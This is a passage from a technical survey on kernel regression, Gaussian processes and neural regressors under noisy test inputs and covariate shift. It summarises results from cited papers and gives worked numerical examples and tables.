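| Length scale | 1 input | 4 inputs | 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| ℓ = 2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| ℓ = 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Noise adds up across inputs. The squared length of the noise vector averages dσ², so with 16 inputs, as in each pixel of the aerosol data, noise moves a reading by about 4σ, or 2 units when σ = 0.5. That distance is two length scales when ℓ = 1 but half a length scale when ℓ = 4.

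A sensible length scale usually grows with the number of inputs, because points lie further apart in more dimensions. Many analysts set ℓ to the median distance between training points. If the clean inputs are independent with variance v each, that distance is about √(2dv), and the leading factor is close to exp(−σ²/(4v)) for any large d. If the noise variance σ² equals v, the factor is about 0.78. The value of 0.17 in the table comes from using a length scale suited to one input in a problem with sixteen inputs.

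Judged by the leading factor alone, the longest length scale would always be best, but a long length scale also removes detail from the model. Suppose the target is y = sin(πx), which has wavelength 2, and many noise-free training examples evenly cover an interval of length 10. Away from the edges, kernel ridge regression with λ = 0.001 returns the same wave with a smaller amplitude. For comparison, always predicting the mean gives a mean squared error of 0.5.

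| Length scale | Fitted amplitude | Error at σ = 0 | Error at σ = 0.25 | Error at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ℓ = 1 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| ℓ = 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Noise flattens the average wave by the same proportion at every length scale. A longer ℓ reduces the damage only because the fitted wave is smaller, which increases the error on clean inputs. At ℓ = 2 the noise does no harm because the model has not learned the wave at all. A long length scale therefore adds little error on clean inputs when the target varies slowly, but much more when the useful signal is in the detail. An analyst can add the expected noise to a validation set and choose the ℓ and λ with the lowest error there.

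### The average prediction and the scatter around it

The averaged kernel gives the mean of many predictions for the same clean input, each made with fresh noise. In practice, the model often has only one noisy reading to predict from, and that prediction may be well above or below the mean. If the clean input determines the target, the expected squared error is the squared difference between the mean prediction and the target, plus the variance of the predictions.

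The variance is often the larger part of the error. In the sine wave example of the previous section, where the model equals the target, the error at kσ = 1 is 0.393. The flattening of the average wave contributes 0.077, and the variance contributes 0.316. On a straight slope, the average prediction doesn't change, so the whole error is variance.

The scores also vary. A training point that coincides with the clean input has a score of 1 without noise. With σ = ℓ/2 and one input, its score has a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.13. With sixteen inputs, the mean is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the relative variation is over four times as large.

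The analysis in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) implies a bound on how much noise can change any single prediction. A kernel regressor is a linear model on a long, possibly infinite, list of features. If noise moves the features by a distance D, the prediction can change by at most D‖f‖, where ‖f‖² is the quantity the ridge penalty limits. For the Gaussian kernel, D = √(2 − 2k(x, x + ε)), where ε is the input noise. This is about |ε|/ℓ for small noise, where ℓ is the kernel's length scale, and never exceeds √2.

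A larger λ lowers ‖f‖ and therefore protects against every kind of input error. Ribeiro and colleagues also show that fitting against the worst feature change of size δ means minimising the average of (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², which closely resembles ridge regression. The bound is for an error in the worst possible direction, and random noise usually does less damage.

### Loss by frequency

Any kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs can be written as a mixture of cosine waves. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, used this fact to speed up kernel methods. Their method draws m frequencies at random, computes the cosine and sine of the input at each, and fits a linear model to the results, which are called random Fourier features. The kernel is then approximately

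k(x, x′) ≈ (1/m) Σ cos(ωⱼ · (x − x′))

For the Gaussian kernel, each component of ωⱼ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/ℓ, so a short length scale ℓ means high frequencies.

Gaussian test noise multiplies the average feature at frequency ω by exp(−σ²|ω|²/2), the same factor by which it multiplies a characteristic function, so high-frequency features shrink the most. The average of this factor over the kernel's random frequencies is (ℓ²/(ℓ² + σ²))^(d/2), which is the leading factor of the averaged kernel.

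The number of inputs, d, matters because the squared length of ω averages d/ℓ². With sixteen inputs, a typical frequency has length 4/ℓ, and noise with σ = ℓ/2 multiplies the component at that frequency by only 0.14. The leading factor exaggerates the damage when the fitted function consists mostly of frequencies lower than the kernel's typical ones, because noise removes less at low frequencies. An isolated bump shrinks by the full factor, but a broad hill built from many overlapping bumps keeps most of its height.

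The frequency view also shows why kernels with a sharp peak are sensitive to input noise. The exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), contains far more high frequencies than the Gaussian kernel. *Gaussian Process Prediction under Gaussian Input Error* (Rahman and Taskin, 2026) gives the averaged form of the exponential kernel for one input. Noise with σ = ℓ/10 lowers the average score of two identical inputs by 7.5% under the exponential kernel, but only 0.5% under the Gaussian kernel.

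Noise shrinks the features of a single reading only on average. The cosine and sine at one frequency are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius one, and noise rotates that point by the angle ω · ε without moving it off the circle. A bag's features are averages over many samples, each rotated by a different angle, and the average of points spread around a circle lies inside it. With 100 samples per bag, the noise causes a tenth as much random scatter as it does for a single reading, so its remaining effect is mostly the predictable shrinkage. Phase features move the averaged point back onto the circle.

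### Gaussian processes with noisy inputs

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and uses the kernel as the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Its mean prediction matches that of kernel ridge regression if the assumed noise variance of the targets equals nλ. It also gives a variance for each prediction, but the standard version assumes the inputs are exact.

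Ignoring input noise makes a kernel regressor's uncertainty intervals too narrow. *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect for a linear function. If the input noise contributes as much variance as the noise in the targets, an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time does so only 83% of the time.

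One remedy is to average the prediction over the clean inputs that could have produced the reading. *Gaussian Process Priors with Uncertain Inputs* (Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2002) developed this for multi-step forecasts, where each uncertain forecast becomes an input to the next. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Bayesian Kernel Models* (Quiñonero Candela, Girard and colleagues) derived analytic expressions for the mean and variance with Gaussian kernels and Gaussian inputs. The mean uses the averaged kernel from above. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models* (Damianou, Titsias and Lawrence, 2014) illustrates that a Gaussian input passed through a nonlinear function can give an output distribution with several peaks, which a mean and a variance describe poorly.

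The result of averaging the model over possible clean inputs depends on the distribution the analyst assumes for them. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on the reading w with variance σ², which amounts to assuming that all clean values are equally common. This is correct for the sine wave with uniform inputs, where averaging over that Gaussian gives the best predictor. For the linear example y = x with Gaussian inputs, the averaging changes nothing, because the average of a straight line over a symmetric distribution is its value at the centre. The error falls only if the analyst uses the actual distribution of clean inputs given the reading, whose mean is the value that regression calibration substitutes.

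McHutchon and Rasmussen, in *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, use an approximation that takes less computation. They replace the function near each reading with a straight line, so input noise acts like extra noise in the target, with variance σ²|∇f|², the slope term from the small-noise formula. The method fits an ordinary Gaussian process, calculates its slope at each training point, adds the extra variance there and refits. Training points on steep slopes therefore have less influence on the new fit. The method also estimates the size of the input noise from the data.

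A test on a nearly square wave used 60 training points, with noise standard deviations of 0.3 for the inputs and 0.05 for the targets. The ordinary Gaussian process estimated the target noise at 0.16 everywhere, because it could only treat the scatter on the steep parts as target noise. The new method estimated 0.052 for the target noise and 0.305 for the input noise. It raised the average log probability of 1,000 noisy test measurements from 0.419 to 0.885, although the mean predictions were very similar. The straight-line approximation implies this, since positive and negative errors cancel along a line and only the variance changes.

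### A test on satellite data

In *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval*, Johnson, Laparra and Camps-Valls (2020) applied the gradient correction to a large real dataset. They predicted surface temperature from infrared spectra recorded by an instrument on the MetOp-A satellite, whose operator publishes estimates of the instrument's noise. The target temperatures came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

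The data covered 13 orbits within 24 hours. Johnson and colleagues discarded the noisiest of the 8,461 spectral channels and compressed the remaining 4,699 into 50 components, which kept 99% of the variance. They trained a standard Gaussian process on 5,000 points and tested it on the other 1,182,600. They computed the standard deviation of each prediction twice, with and without a term for the known input noise.

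Only the uncertainty estimates improved. Both versions used the same trained model and mean prediction, with a mean absolute error of about 2°C and an R² of 0.97 (the share of the variation in temperature that the model explains). The average gap between the predicted standard deviation and the actual absolute error fell from 1.92 to 1.20, and the root mean squared gap fell from 2.81 to 2.05. The corrected map also showed high uncertainty where temperature changes sharply from place to place, and many of the large errors were in those regions.

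The correction can only increase the predicted standard deviation, so the smaller gap suggests that the original values were too low overall. The smaller gap doesn't show whether a 95% interval contains the true temperature 95% of the time, because even perfect standard deviations would differ from individual errors. The training and test points also came from the same instrument and orbits, so the experiment had no noise mismatch.

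### Later comparisons

Luo and colleagues compared several methods on problems where each input is a cloud of noisy readings. In a simulation with one input, a standard Gaussian process on each cloud's average reading had an RMSE of 0.309, and its 90% intervals contained 65% of the test targets. The method of Girard and colleagues did worse on both measures, with an RMSE of 0.346 and intervals that contained 57% of the targets. A kernel based on the distance between whole clouds had an RMSE of 0.301, and its intervals contained 97%.

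The ranking was different on data from a particle accelerator. The inputs were the strengths of five magnets, each known to within a tolerance, and the target was a measure of beam quality. The method of Girard and colleagues lowered the RMSE from 0.219 to 0.134 with a tolerance of 5%, and from 0.218 to 0.129 with a tolerance of 0.5%. The tenfold change in input noise hardly changed either model's error, so most of the improvement probably did not come from correcting for noise. In both problems, the test inputs had the same kind of noise as the training inputs.

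### When the training inputs are noisy too

In spatial statistics, the uncertain inputs are usually the recorded locations of the training data. Cervone and Pillai (2015), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Location Errors*, analyse a method that averages the kernel over these errors. If each training location has an error of variance τ², the kernel between two training points includes both errors, so 2τ² replaces σ² in the averaged-kernel formula. The variance is τ² between a training point and an exact test location, and τ² + σ² if the test location has an independent error of variance σ². The same method can therefore represent a noise mismatch when the analyst knows both variances.

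A simpler option is to ignore the location errors and assume more noise in the targets, which is equivalent to a larger λ in kernel ridge regression. Cervone and Pillai object that this doesn't reproduce the blurring of the kernel. *Gaussian Processes with Input Location Error* (2020) shows that it predicts equally well in the limit of dense data, but can do much worse with a small sample and large noise. With neither correction, the model assumes exact data, so if two recorded locations almost coincide but their values differ, it must fit an extremely steep function between them. Cervone and Pillai prove that one extra observation in a bad place can then increase the error without limit.

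Noise in the training locations can improve predictions. Suppose the only observation lies two length scales from the test location. With exact locations, the observation leaves 98% of the function's variance unexplained. With a location error whose standard deviation is one length scale, ℓ, and the averaged kernel, 93% remains unexplained. The error drops because the true location is sometimes much closer to the test location, where an observation is far more informative. Cervone and Pillai prove that some amount of noise helps whenever the single observation is more than ℓ√d away, and Rahman and Taskin give a criterion for any number of observations. They also prove that the error approaches that of the mean predictor as the noise grows, so the benefit eventually disappears.

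These corrections need a value for the noise variance, but the value may not have to be very accurate. *DnNP* (2026) trains a neural network to predict functions drawn from a Gaussian process, given example points with noisy inputs. The true noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. When the researchers trained the network with assumed values between half and twice that, its RMSE stayed between 0.363 and 0.406.

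The training targets can also help to locate the training inputs. *PDE-constrained Gaussian process surrogate modeling with uncertain data locations* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2023) combines data at exactly known locations with data at uncertain ones. If a measured value fits the surrounding function in only one place, the measurement was probably made near there, and the method averages its predictions over the locations that remain plausible. A noisy test input has no measured target, so its error can't be narrowed down this way.

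## What does the theory of covariate shift guarantee for kernel regression, and does it cover noisy inputs?

Covariate shift theory bounds the test error using the likelihood ratio of test to training inputs, without the noise variance that the corrections in the previous section need. Its guarantees require a limit on this ratio and an unchanged p(y | x). They don't cover measurement noise, which changes p(y | x), even though many papers treat noisy inputs as covariate shift. Gaussian noise also makes the ratio unbounded when the clean inputs are Gaussian.

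### When the likelihood ratio has an upper limit

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study kernel ridge regression when the likelihood ratio is at most some number B. They assume that the regression function g* belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions f that the kernel can represent with finite complexity ‖f‖.

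Their bound depends on the kernel's eigenvalues. We can split a kernel into a list of patterns, k(x, x′) = Σ μⱼφⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′), where the patterns φⱼ are uncorrelated over the test inputs and each has an average square of 1. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are sines and cosines. The eigenvalue μⱼ is the weight of pattern j, and it is usually large for smooth patterns and small for detailed ones. With high probability, the fitted regressor f satisfies

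average of (f − g*)² over test inputs ≤ 4λB‖g*‖² + 80η²B · (log n)/n · Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λB)

Here η² is the variance of the noise in the training targets, and the ridge penalty λ must be at least 10/n for a Gaussian kernel.

The first term bounds the squared bias, which arises because the penalty shrinks the fit. This bound grows with λ and with the complexity of g*. The second term bounds the variance, the error from noise in the targets. Each part of its sum is close to 1 when μⱼ is much larger than λB and close to 0 when μⱼ is much smaller, so the sum roughly counts the patterns the model can fit, and it falls as λ increases. The constants 4 and 80 are loose, so the bound is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size.

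Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1/j². With the best λ, the bound is proportional to (B log n / n)^(2/3), so a shift with B = 8 makes it four times as large. Cutting the training set to one eighth of its size would have roughly the same effect. The best λ is proportional to B^(−1/3), so it is half as large at B = 8 as without a shift.

This regression uses no weights. If the ratio is at most B, every region's share of the training inputs is at least 1/B of its share of the test inputs. With enough data, the training set therefore covers every region that matters for the test error, and the function to learn is the same for training and test inputs. The analyst needs to know only B, which is used to set λ. Ma and colleagues also prove that for every B there is a pair of distributions for which no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor, even if it uses the exact ratio.

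However, the penalty on complexity has to be flexible. Another standard method sets a fixed limit instead, minimising the training error over all functions no more complex than g*. This method is also optimal without a shift, but Ma and colleagues construct shifts with B near n^(2/3) for which its worst-case error never falls below a fixed level, while that of ridge regression falls as n^(−2/9). In simulations of such shifts with 8,000 to 128,000 examples, the ridge fit became more complex as B grew, and a fixed limit rules out those more complex fits.

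### Unbounded ratios and importance weighting

If the likelihood ratio has no upper limit, some regions can contain many test inputs and hardly any training inputs. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's squared error by its likelihood ratio ρ(xᵢ), so the weighted training error of any fixed function equals its test error on average. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) give the resulting coefficients as c = (K + nλR⁻¹)⁻¹y, where R is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Each example in effect has its own penalty, nλ/ρ(xᵢ), so the fit follows the examples with large weights most closely.

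Weighting increases the variance, because a few examples with very large weights can dominate the fit. Ma and colleagues therefore cap the weights at √(nV²), where V² is a limit on the second moment of the ratio, the average of ρ(x)² over the training inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, the error then scales as before with V² in place of B, so n examples give about the same accuracy as n/V² examples would without the shift. The second moment is never larger than B, and it can be finite when B is infinite. However, the analyst must know the ratio itself and not only its maximum. The theorem also assumes that all the patterns φⱼ stay below a common limit, which is true of sines and cosines but not of the patterns of a Gaussian kernel with Gaussian inputs.

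*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes two related tools. The first raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which gives a compromise between weighted and unweighted fitting. The second, importance-weighted cross-validation, applies the weights to the errors on held-out training examples, so the analyst can choose λ for the test distribution without test targets.

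### When the model class is wrong

Gogolashvili and colleagues drop the assumption that the model can represent g*. As the data grow, unweighted kernel ridge regression then converges to the best available approximation of g* for the training inputs, while importance-weighted regression converges to the best one for the test inputs.

Suppose, for example, that y = x³ and the model is a straight line. For Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the best slope is 3. If the variance rises to 1.5, the best slope rises to 4.5, because more inputs lie where the cubic is steep. When the extra variance is in the true inputs rather than from noise, changing the slope from 3 to 4.5 lowers the mean squared error from 23.6 to 20.3.

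Linear kernels, polynomial kernels, and kernels built from a fixed number of random Fourier features all have this problem. A Gaussian kernel can approximate almost any function, so if the ratio is bounded, the weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same function. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) extends the theory to regression functions outside the RKHS and to other ways of limiting complexity, such as stopping gradient descent early. Both papers find that capping the weights can nearly restore the learning rate achieved when the ratio is bounded.

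### Testing the conditions on Gaussian noise

Let the training inputs be clean and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the test inputs have variance s². Independent noise of variance σ² gives s² = 1 + σ². The likelihood ratio is

ρ(x) = (1/s) · exp((1 − 1/s²)x²/2)

For any s² above 1, this ratio grows without limit as x moves away from zero, so no finite B exists, however small the noise. At s² = 1.5, the ratio is 0.8 at x = 0, 3.7 at x = 3 and 329 at x = 6.

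The second moment is 1/(s√(2 − s²)) for one input. For several independent inputs, the second moments multiply.

| Test variance s² | Second moment, 1 input | Second moment, 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.68 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 2.29 | about 590,000 |
| 2 or more | infinite | infinite |

With sixteen inputs and s² = 1.5, ten thousand training examples give a guarantee about as strong as a thousand would without the shift. At s² = 1.9, the guarantee is useless for any realistic dataset. If the training inputs also contain noise of variance τ², the second moment is finite only while σ² is below v + 2τ², where v is the variance of the clean input. In the earlier linear example, a fitted line becomes worse than the mean predictor at the same noise level, although the two thresholds come from different calculations.

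Gogolashvili and colleagues assume that every moment of the ratio is finite, and Liu and Guo use an equivalent condition for uncapped weights. The k-th moment over the training inputs is finite only if k is less than s²/(s² − 1), which is 3 at s² = 1.5 and 11 at s² = 1.1. Every Gaussian test distribution wider than the training distribution therefore violates the condition.

Discarding all readings beyond ±4 would bound the ratio, but with many inputs the bound would be too large to help much. At s² = 1.5 it would be about 12 for one input and 10¹⁷ for sixteen. If the mismatch is reversed, so that the training inputs have variance 1.5 and the test inputs have variance 1, the ratio's maximum is much smaller. It occurs at the centre and is 1.22 for one input and 26 for sixteen.

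### The wrong target

Even when the ratio meets the conditions, the theorems bound the wrong error for measurement noise. They bound the difference between the prediction f(x) and g*(x), but g*(x) is not the best prediction from a noisy reading.

In the linear example y = x with test noise of variance 0.5, the second moment is only 1.15, and a model trained on plenty of clean data learns f(x) = x. This model has no error if the extra variation in the test inputs is real. If the variation is measurement noise, the mean squared error is 0.5, of which 0.33 is unavoidable and 0.17 comes from using g* instead of the best predictor for noisy readings. More clean training data reduces neither part. In any linear model, measurement noise adds error in proportion to the squared weights, while real extra variation adds error in proportion to the squared errors in the fitted weights, which vanish as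 the training data grow.

The theory can also fail to account for the problem at all. For example, B = 1 at every noise level for the earlier sine wave with a uniformly distributed angle.

Importance weighting can increase the error under measurement noise. These are the mean squared errors for the cubic example when the test inputs have variance 1.5:

| Slope of the line | Extra variance is real | Extra variance is measurement noise |
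|---|---|---|
| 2 (best under measurement noise) | 29.6 | 9.0 |
| 3 (unweighted fit) | 23.6 | 10.5 |
| 4.5 (importance-weighted fit) | 20.3 | 18.4 |

Weighting makes the fitted line steeper because it gives more influence to extreme training inputs, where the cubic is steep. But the line should be flatter under measurement noise, because an extreme noisy reading usually comes from a less extreme clean value. The weighted line therefore has a larger error under measurement noise than the mean predictor, whose error is 15. Importance-weighted cross-validation would still select the weighted line, because it estimates the error in the middle column.

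Under the bound for a limited ratio, the best penalty λ shrinks as B grows, but in the linear example the best λ against measurement noise is σ², which grows with the noise.

Later theory also assumes that p(y | x) stays the same. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the error under this assumption. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a method by Wang that chooses λ with pseudo-labels, which are a model's predictions for unlabelled test inputs. If the model learned from clean inputs, its errors on noisy readings would carry over into the pseudo-labels.

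### An exact formula for the average error

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derived a formula for the test error averaged over training sets, whereas the bounds so far concern the worst case. The formula applies to any kernel and any training and test input distributions, but it also assumes that the target function stays the same. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, so the evidence for the formula is mainly its agreement with experiments.

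In this formula the patterns φⱼ are uncorrelated over the training inputs instead of the test inputs. Let g* = Σ aⱼφⱼ. On average, the model learns a fraction nμⱼ/(nμⱼ + κ) of pattern j, where κ is an effective penalty that depends on λ, n and the eigenvalues. The part it misses is bⱼ = κaⱼ/(nμⱼ + κ). The overlap matrix O contains the average of φᵢφⱼ over the test inputs for every pair of patterns, and without a shift it is the identity matrix. Rearranged, the formula is

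average test error = Σ bᵢOᵢⱼbⱼ + (γ′/(1 − γ)) · (Σ bⱼ² + η²)

The first part is the average square of the missing function over the test inputs. The second is the variance between training sets, where γ is the sum of the squared learned fractions divided by n, and γ′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by Oⱼⱼ.

A shift can lower the error because O depends on where the test inputs fall. If they fall where the poorly learned patterns are small, the missing part of the function adds less error than it did on the training distribution. For example, if a linear model is fitted to a linear target and the test inputs lie close to zero, the target and the prediction are both close to zero, so even a badly fitted slope adds little error.

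Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines, with targets of −1 and 1. They used the formula to find weights on the test images that would lower the error, and others that would raise it. They ran kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide networks, and trained networks with 2,000 units per layer. The errors of both closely matched the predictions.

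Another experiment kept the test distribution fixed and optimised the training distribution for 30 examples. The best training distribution gave more weight to images close to their class average. It lowered the error at that sample size, but a distribution chosen for few examples could do worse with more. The formula applies only to networks that behave like kernel regressors, and finding the best training distribution requires knowing the test distribution.

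### Harder and easier shifts

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, ranked shifts by how much they increase error. They studied ridge regression on random nonlinear features of Gaussian inputs, with a target that is a linear function plus noise, and derived the exact error in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, examples and features are all large.

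Ordinary least squares shows the idea. With d inputs and n examples, the expected error is

η² · d/(n − d − 1) · average of qᵢ/pᵢ

where pᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along their i-th main direction of variation, and qᵢ is the variance of the test inputs along that direction. The fitted weights are least certain where the training inputs vary least, so extra test variation there costs the most. A shift is "hard" if it does not reduce the total variance and qᵢ/pᵢ is largest in the directions where pᵢ is smallest.

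Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every input gives qᵢ/pᵢ = 1 + σ²/pᵢ, which is always a hard shift by this definition. Suppose half of the directions have training variance 4 and half have 0.25. Noise of variance 1 gives ratios of 1.25 and 5, which multiplies the error by 3.1. Test variances of 4.2 and 0.05 instead keep the same total as in training but lower the error by 37.5%, because variation has moved to the directions with high training variance.

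Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, for random features, a harder shift gives a higher error if the training and test inputs have the same overall scale and the noise in the targets is not too large. Adding noise to the test inputs increases their scale, so the result applies directly only after the analyst rescales them.

Larger models are more robust to these shifts. Without a ridge penalty and with more features than examples, adding features never widens the gap between the error under a hard shift and the error without one. As the number of features changes, the error under the shift is a linear function of the error without it, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts when the scales are equal. Simulations with 512 inputs and about 1,000 examples agreed well with the formulas. Larger models are more robust because they fit g* better, but this does not remove the error from measurement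 noise, which remains even when the model equals g*.

The exact formula also shows that lowering λ under a shift is not always best. When the scales are equal and the number of features is very large, the best λ does not depend on the shift. With fewer features than examples, the best λ was much larger under a hard shift than without a shift.

### Many inputs and large datasets

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*, analysed importance weighting when the number of input variables is comparable to the number of examples. They show that suitable weights can reduce the variance by acting as a separate penalty on each example. When λ is close to zero, their bound on the bias contains a part that depends only on the shift, so no choice of weights reduces it. With a well-chosen λ, the bias can still approach zero. If the fit passes exactly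 through every training point, the weights have no effect, because they multiply errors of zero. These results are upper bounds, so the actual error may be smaller.

Weighted kernel regression is as slow as ordinary kernel regression. Della Vecchia and colleagues speed it up with the Nyström method, which builds the prediction from similarities to only m of the n training inputs. This reduces the number of operations from about n³ to about m³ + m²n. They prove that the method keeps the best known learning rates for weighted regression, and in a typical case m needs to be only about √n · log n. For unbounded ratios, the proof again requires all moments of the ratio to be finite, which excludes Gaussian test inputs with a wider spread than the training inputs.

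The experiments tested the method on four collections of motion-sensor recordings, using one person's recordings for training and another's for testing. They used a Gaussian kernel and weights estimated from the data.

| Dataset | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted | Error, weighted with Nyström | Training time, weighted → with Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR70+ | 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1,785 → 89 s |
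| HARChildren | 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 809 → 8.0 s |
| HHAR | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1,034 → 6.5 s |
| WISDM | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3,364 → 9.9 s |

Weighting cut the mean squared error by 38% to 51%, even though a Gaussian kernel should not need weighting when data is unlimited and the ratio of test to training density is bounded. Weighting may have helped because the datasets had only 15,000 to 25,000 training examples and the density ratio between two people's recordings may be very large. The experiment added no noise, so the gain applies to differences between people. With a noisier sensor, weighting could increase the error.

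## Do neural network regressors fail differently from kernel regressors?

Small amounts of noise harm neural networks and Gaussian-kernel regressors in much the same way, but their predictions can differ sharply for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Covariate shift theory describes how well a model learns, but not what it predicts for such inputs.

### Near the training data

Many neural regressors use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes one linear function in each. If the noise does not move an input out of its region, the added squared error is the noise variance σ² times the squared slope in that region. Larger noise moves inputs into neighbouring regions with different slopes.

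More clean training data doesn't remove the error caused by noisy test inputs. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted y = x² between −3 and 3 with ReLU networks that could bend in at most twelve places. Going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error on clean inputs from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the bends moved to better positions. But the target has an average squared slope of 12 over this range, so test noise of variance 0.01 adds about 0.12 to the mean squared error of even a perfect fit. A kernel regressor that fits the same curve has the same slopes, so the noise adds the same error.

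### Far from the training data

Beyond the training data, a ReLU network's predictions continue in a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that for very wide two-layer networks, the slope of the prediction along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and its difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. In experiments with other depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range. A network fitted to y = x² up to x = 3 therefore predicts roughly 6x − 9 beyond that point, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36.

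A Gaussian kernel behaves in the opposite way: with centred targets, its prediction returns to the training average.

Other network designs lie between these extremes. The sigmoid function flattens out at both ends. A sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to the same curve levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the value of 9 at the edge of the data. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the average output of a very wide network bounded everywhere. Without it, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In the paper's experiments with one input variable, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation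 soon levelled off.

Which behaviour does the least damage depends on why the input is extreme. Take the example y = x again, with clean inputs of variance 1, and suppose three models all predict x correctly between −3 and 3 but differ outside that range. These are their mean squared errors:

| Prediction beyond ±3 | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 | Noise variance 16 | Real variation, input variance 5 |
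|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the line | 1.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 0 |
| Stays at 3 or −3 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 5.62 | 0.34 |
| Returns to the mean, 0 | 1.00 | 2.16 | 2.31 | 3.07 |

Under heavy measurement noise, returning to the mean is by far the safest behavior, because an extreme reading is weak evidence of the true value. It still does worse than always predicting the mean, which has an error of 1, because many readings between −3 and 3 are also badly wrong. If the extra variation in the inputs is real, the ranking reverses and the straight line predicts perfectly.

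Linear extrapolation isn't always more accurate under real shifts, however. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on smaller proteins to predict a measure of structural difference, then tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in the target, compared with 31% for networks without it. On held-out small proteins, the two were almost equal, at about 60% and 58%. The networks without layer normalisation made more extreme predictions, which evidently didn't match most of the targets.

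### Drift towards the best constant

Straight-line continuation is easiest to see with one or two inputs. For images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs moved away from the training data, predictions often drifted towards the constant that minimises the average training loss. With squared error, this constant is the mean of the training targets. This behaviour is closer to that of a Gaussian kernel.

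They trained networks on eight datasets, six with classes as targets and two with continuous targets:

| Training data | Target | Shifted test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Class | Corrupted photographs |
| ImageNet, photographs | Class | Artistic renditions, and sketches |
| OfficeHome, product images | Class | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 and non-living-26 (two datasets) | Class | New subclasses of the same classes |
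| Amazon reviews | Class | Misclassified reviews by other users |
| SkinLesionPixels, images of skin lesions | Continuous | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, photographs of faces | Age | Blurred photographs |

The image models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, and the text model was a transformer. For the two continuous targets, each network predicted a mean and a standard deviation. The models trained with squared error instead predicted the reward for choosing each class or for abstaining.

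Kang and colleagues measured the size of each shift by training a second, simpler model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. For images, this was a linear classifier on features from an existing network. The shift score is the average probability that this model assigned to the correct label on the test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets look identical and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. A high score doesn't always mean worse predictions. For example, a test set that contains only one kind of training image is easy to recognise, but the network being tested may still handle it well.

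They also measured how far the predictions were from the best constant, using the mean squared difference for the reward models and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) for the others. Comparing these distances between test sets is fair only if the targets have a similar distribution in each set, because each distance is an average over its set.

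The distance fell as the shift score rose, for all three loss functions and both kinds of network. Shrinking outputs alone can't explain this, because in an illustrative experiment on rotated digits and noisy photographs, networks that predicted a variance gave larger variances as the shift grew, and the best constant also has a larger variance.

### How the features shrink

The weights of each layer form a matrix, and most layers also add biases, which are learned numbers that don't depend on the input. Kang and colleagues explain the drift in four steps:

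1. After training, each weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly in those directions.
2. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so the matrix passes on less of their length.
3. The loss builds up from layer to layer. If each of five layers lost 30% of the length, 17% would remain.
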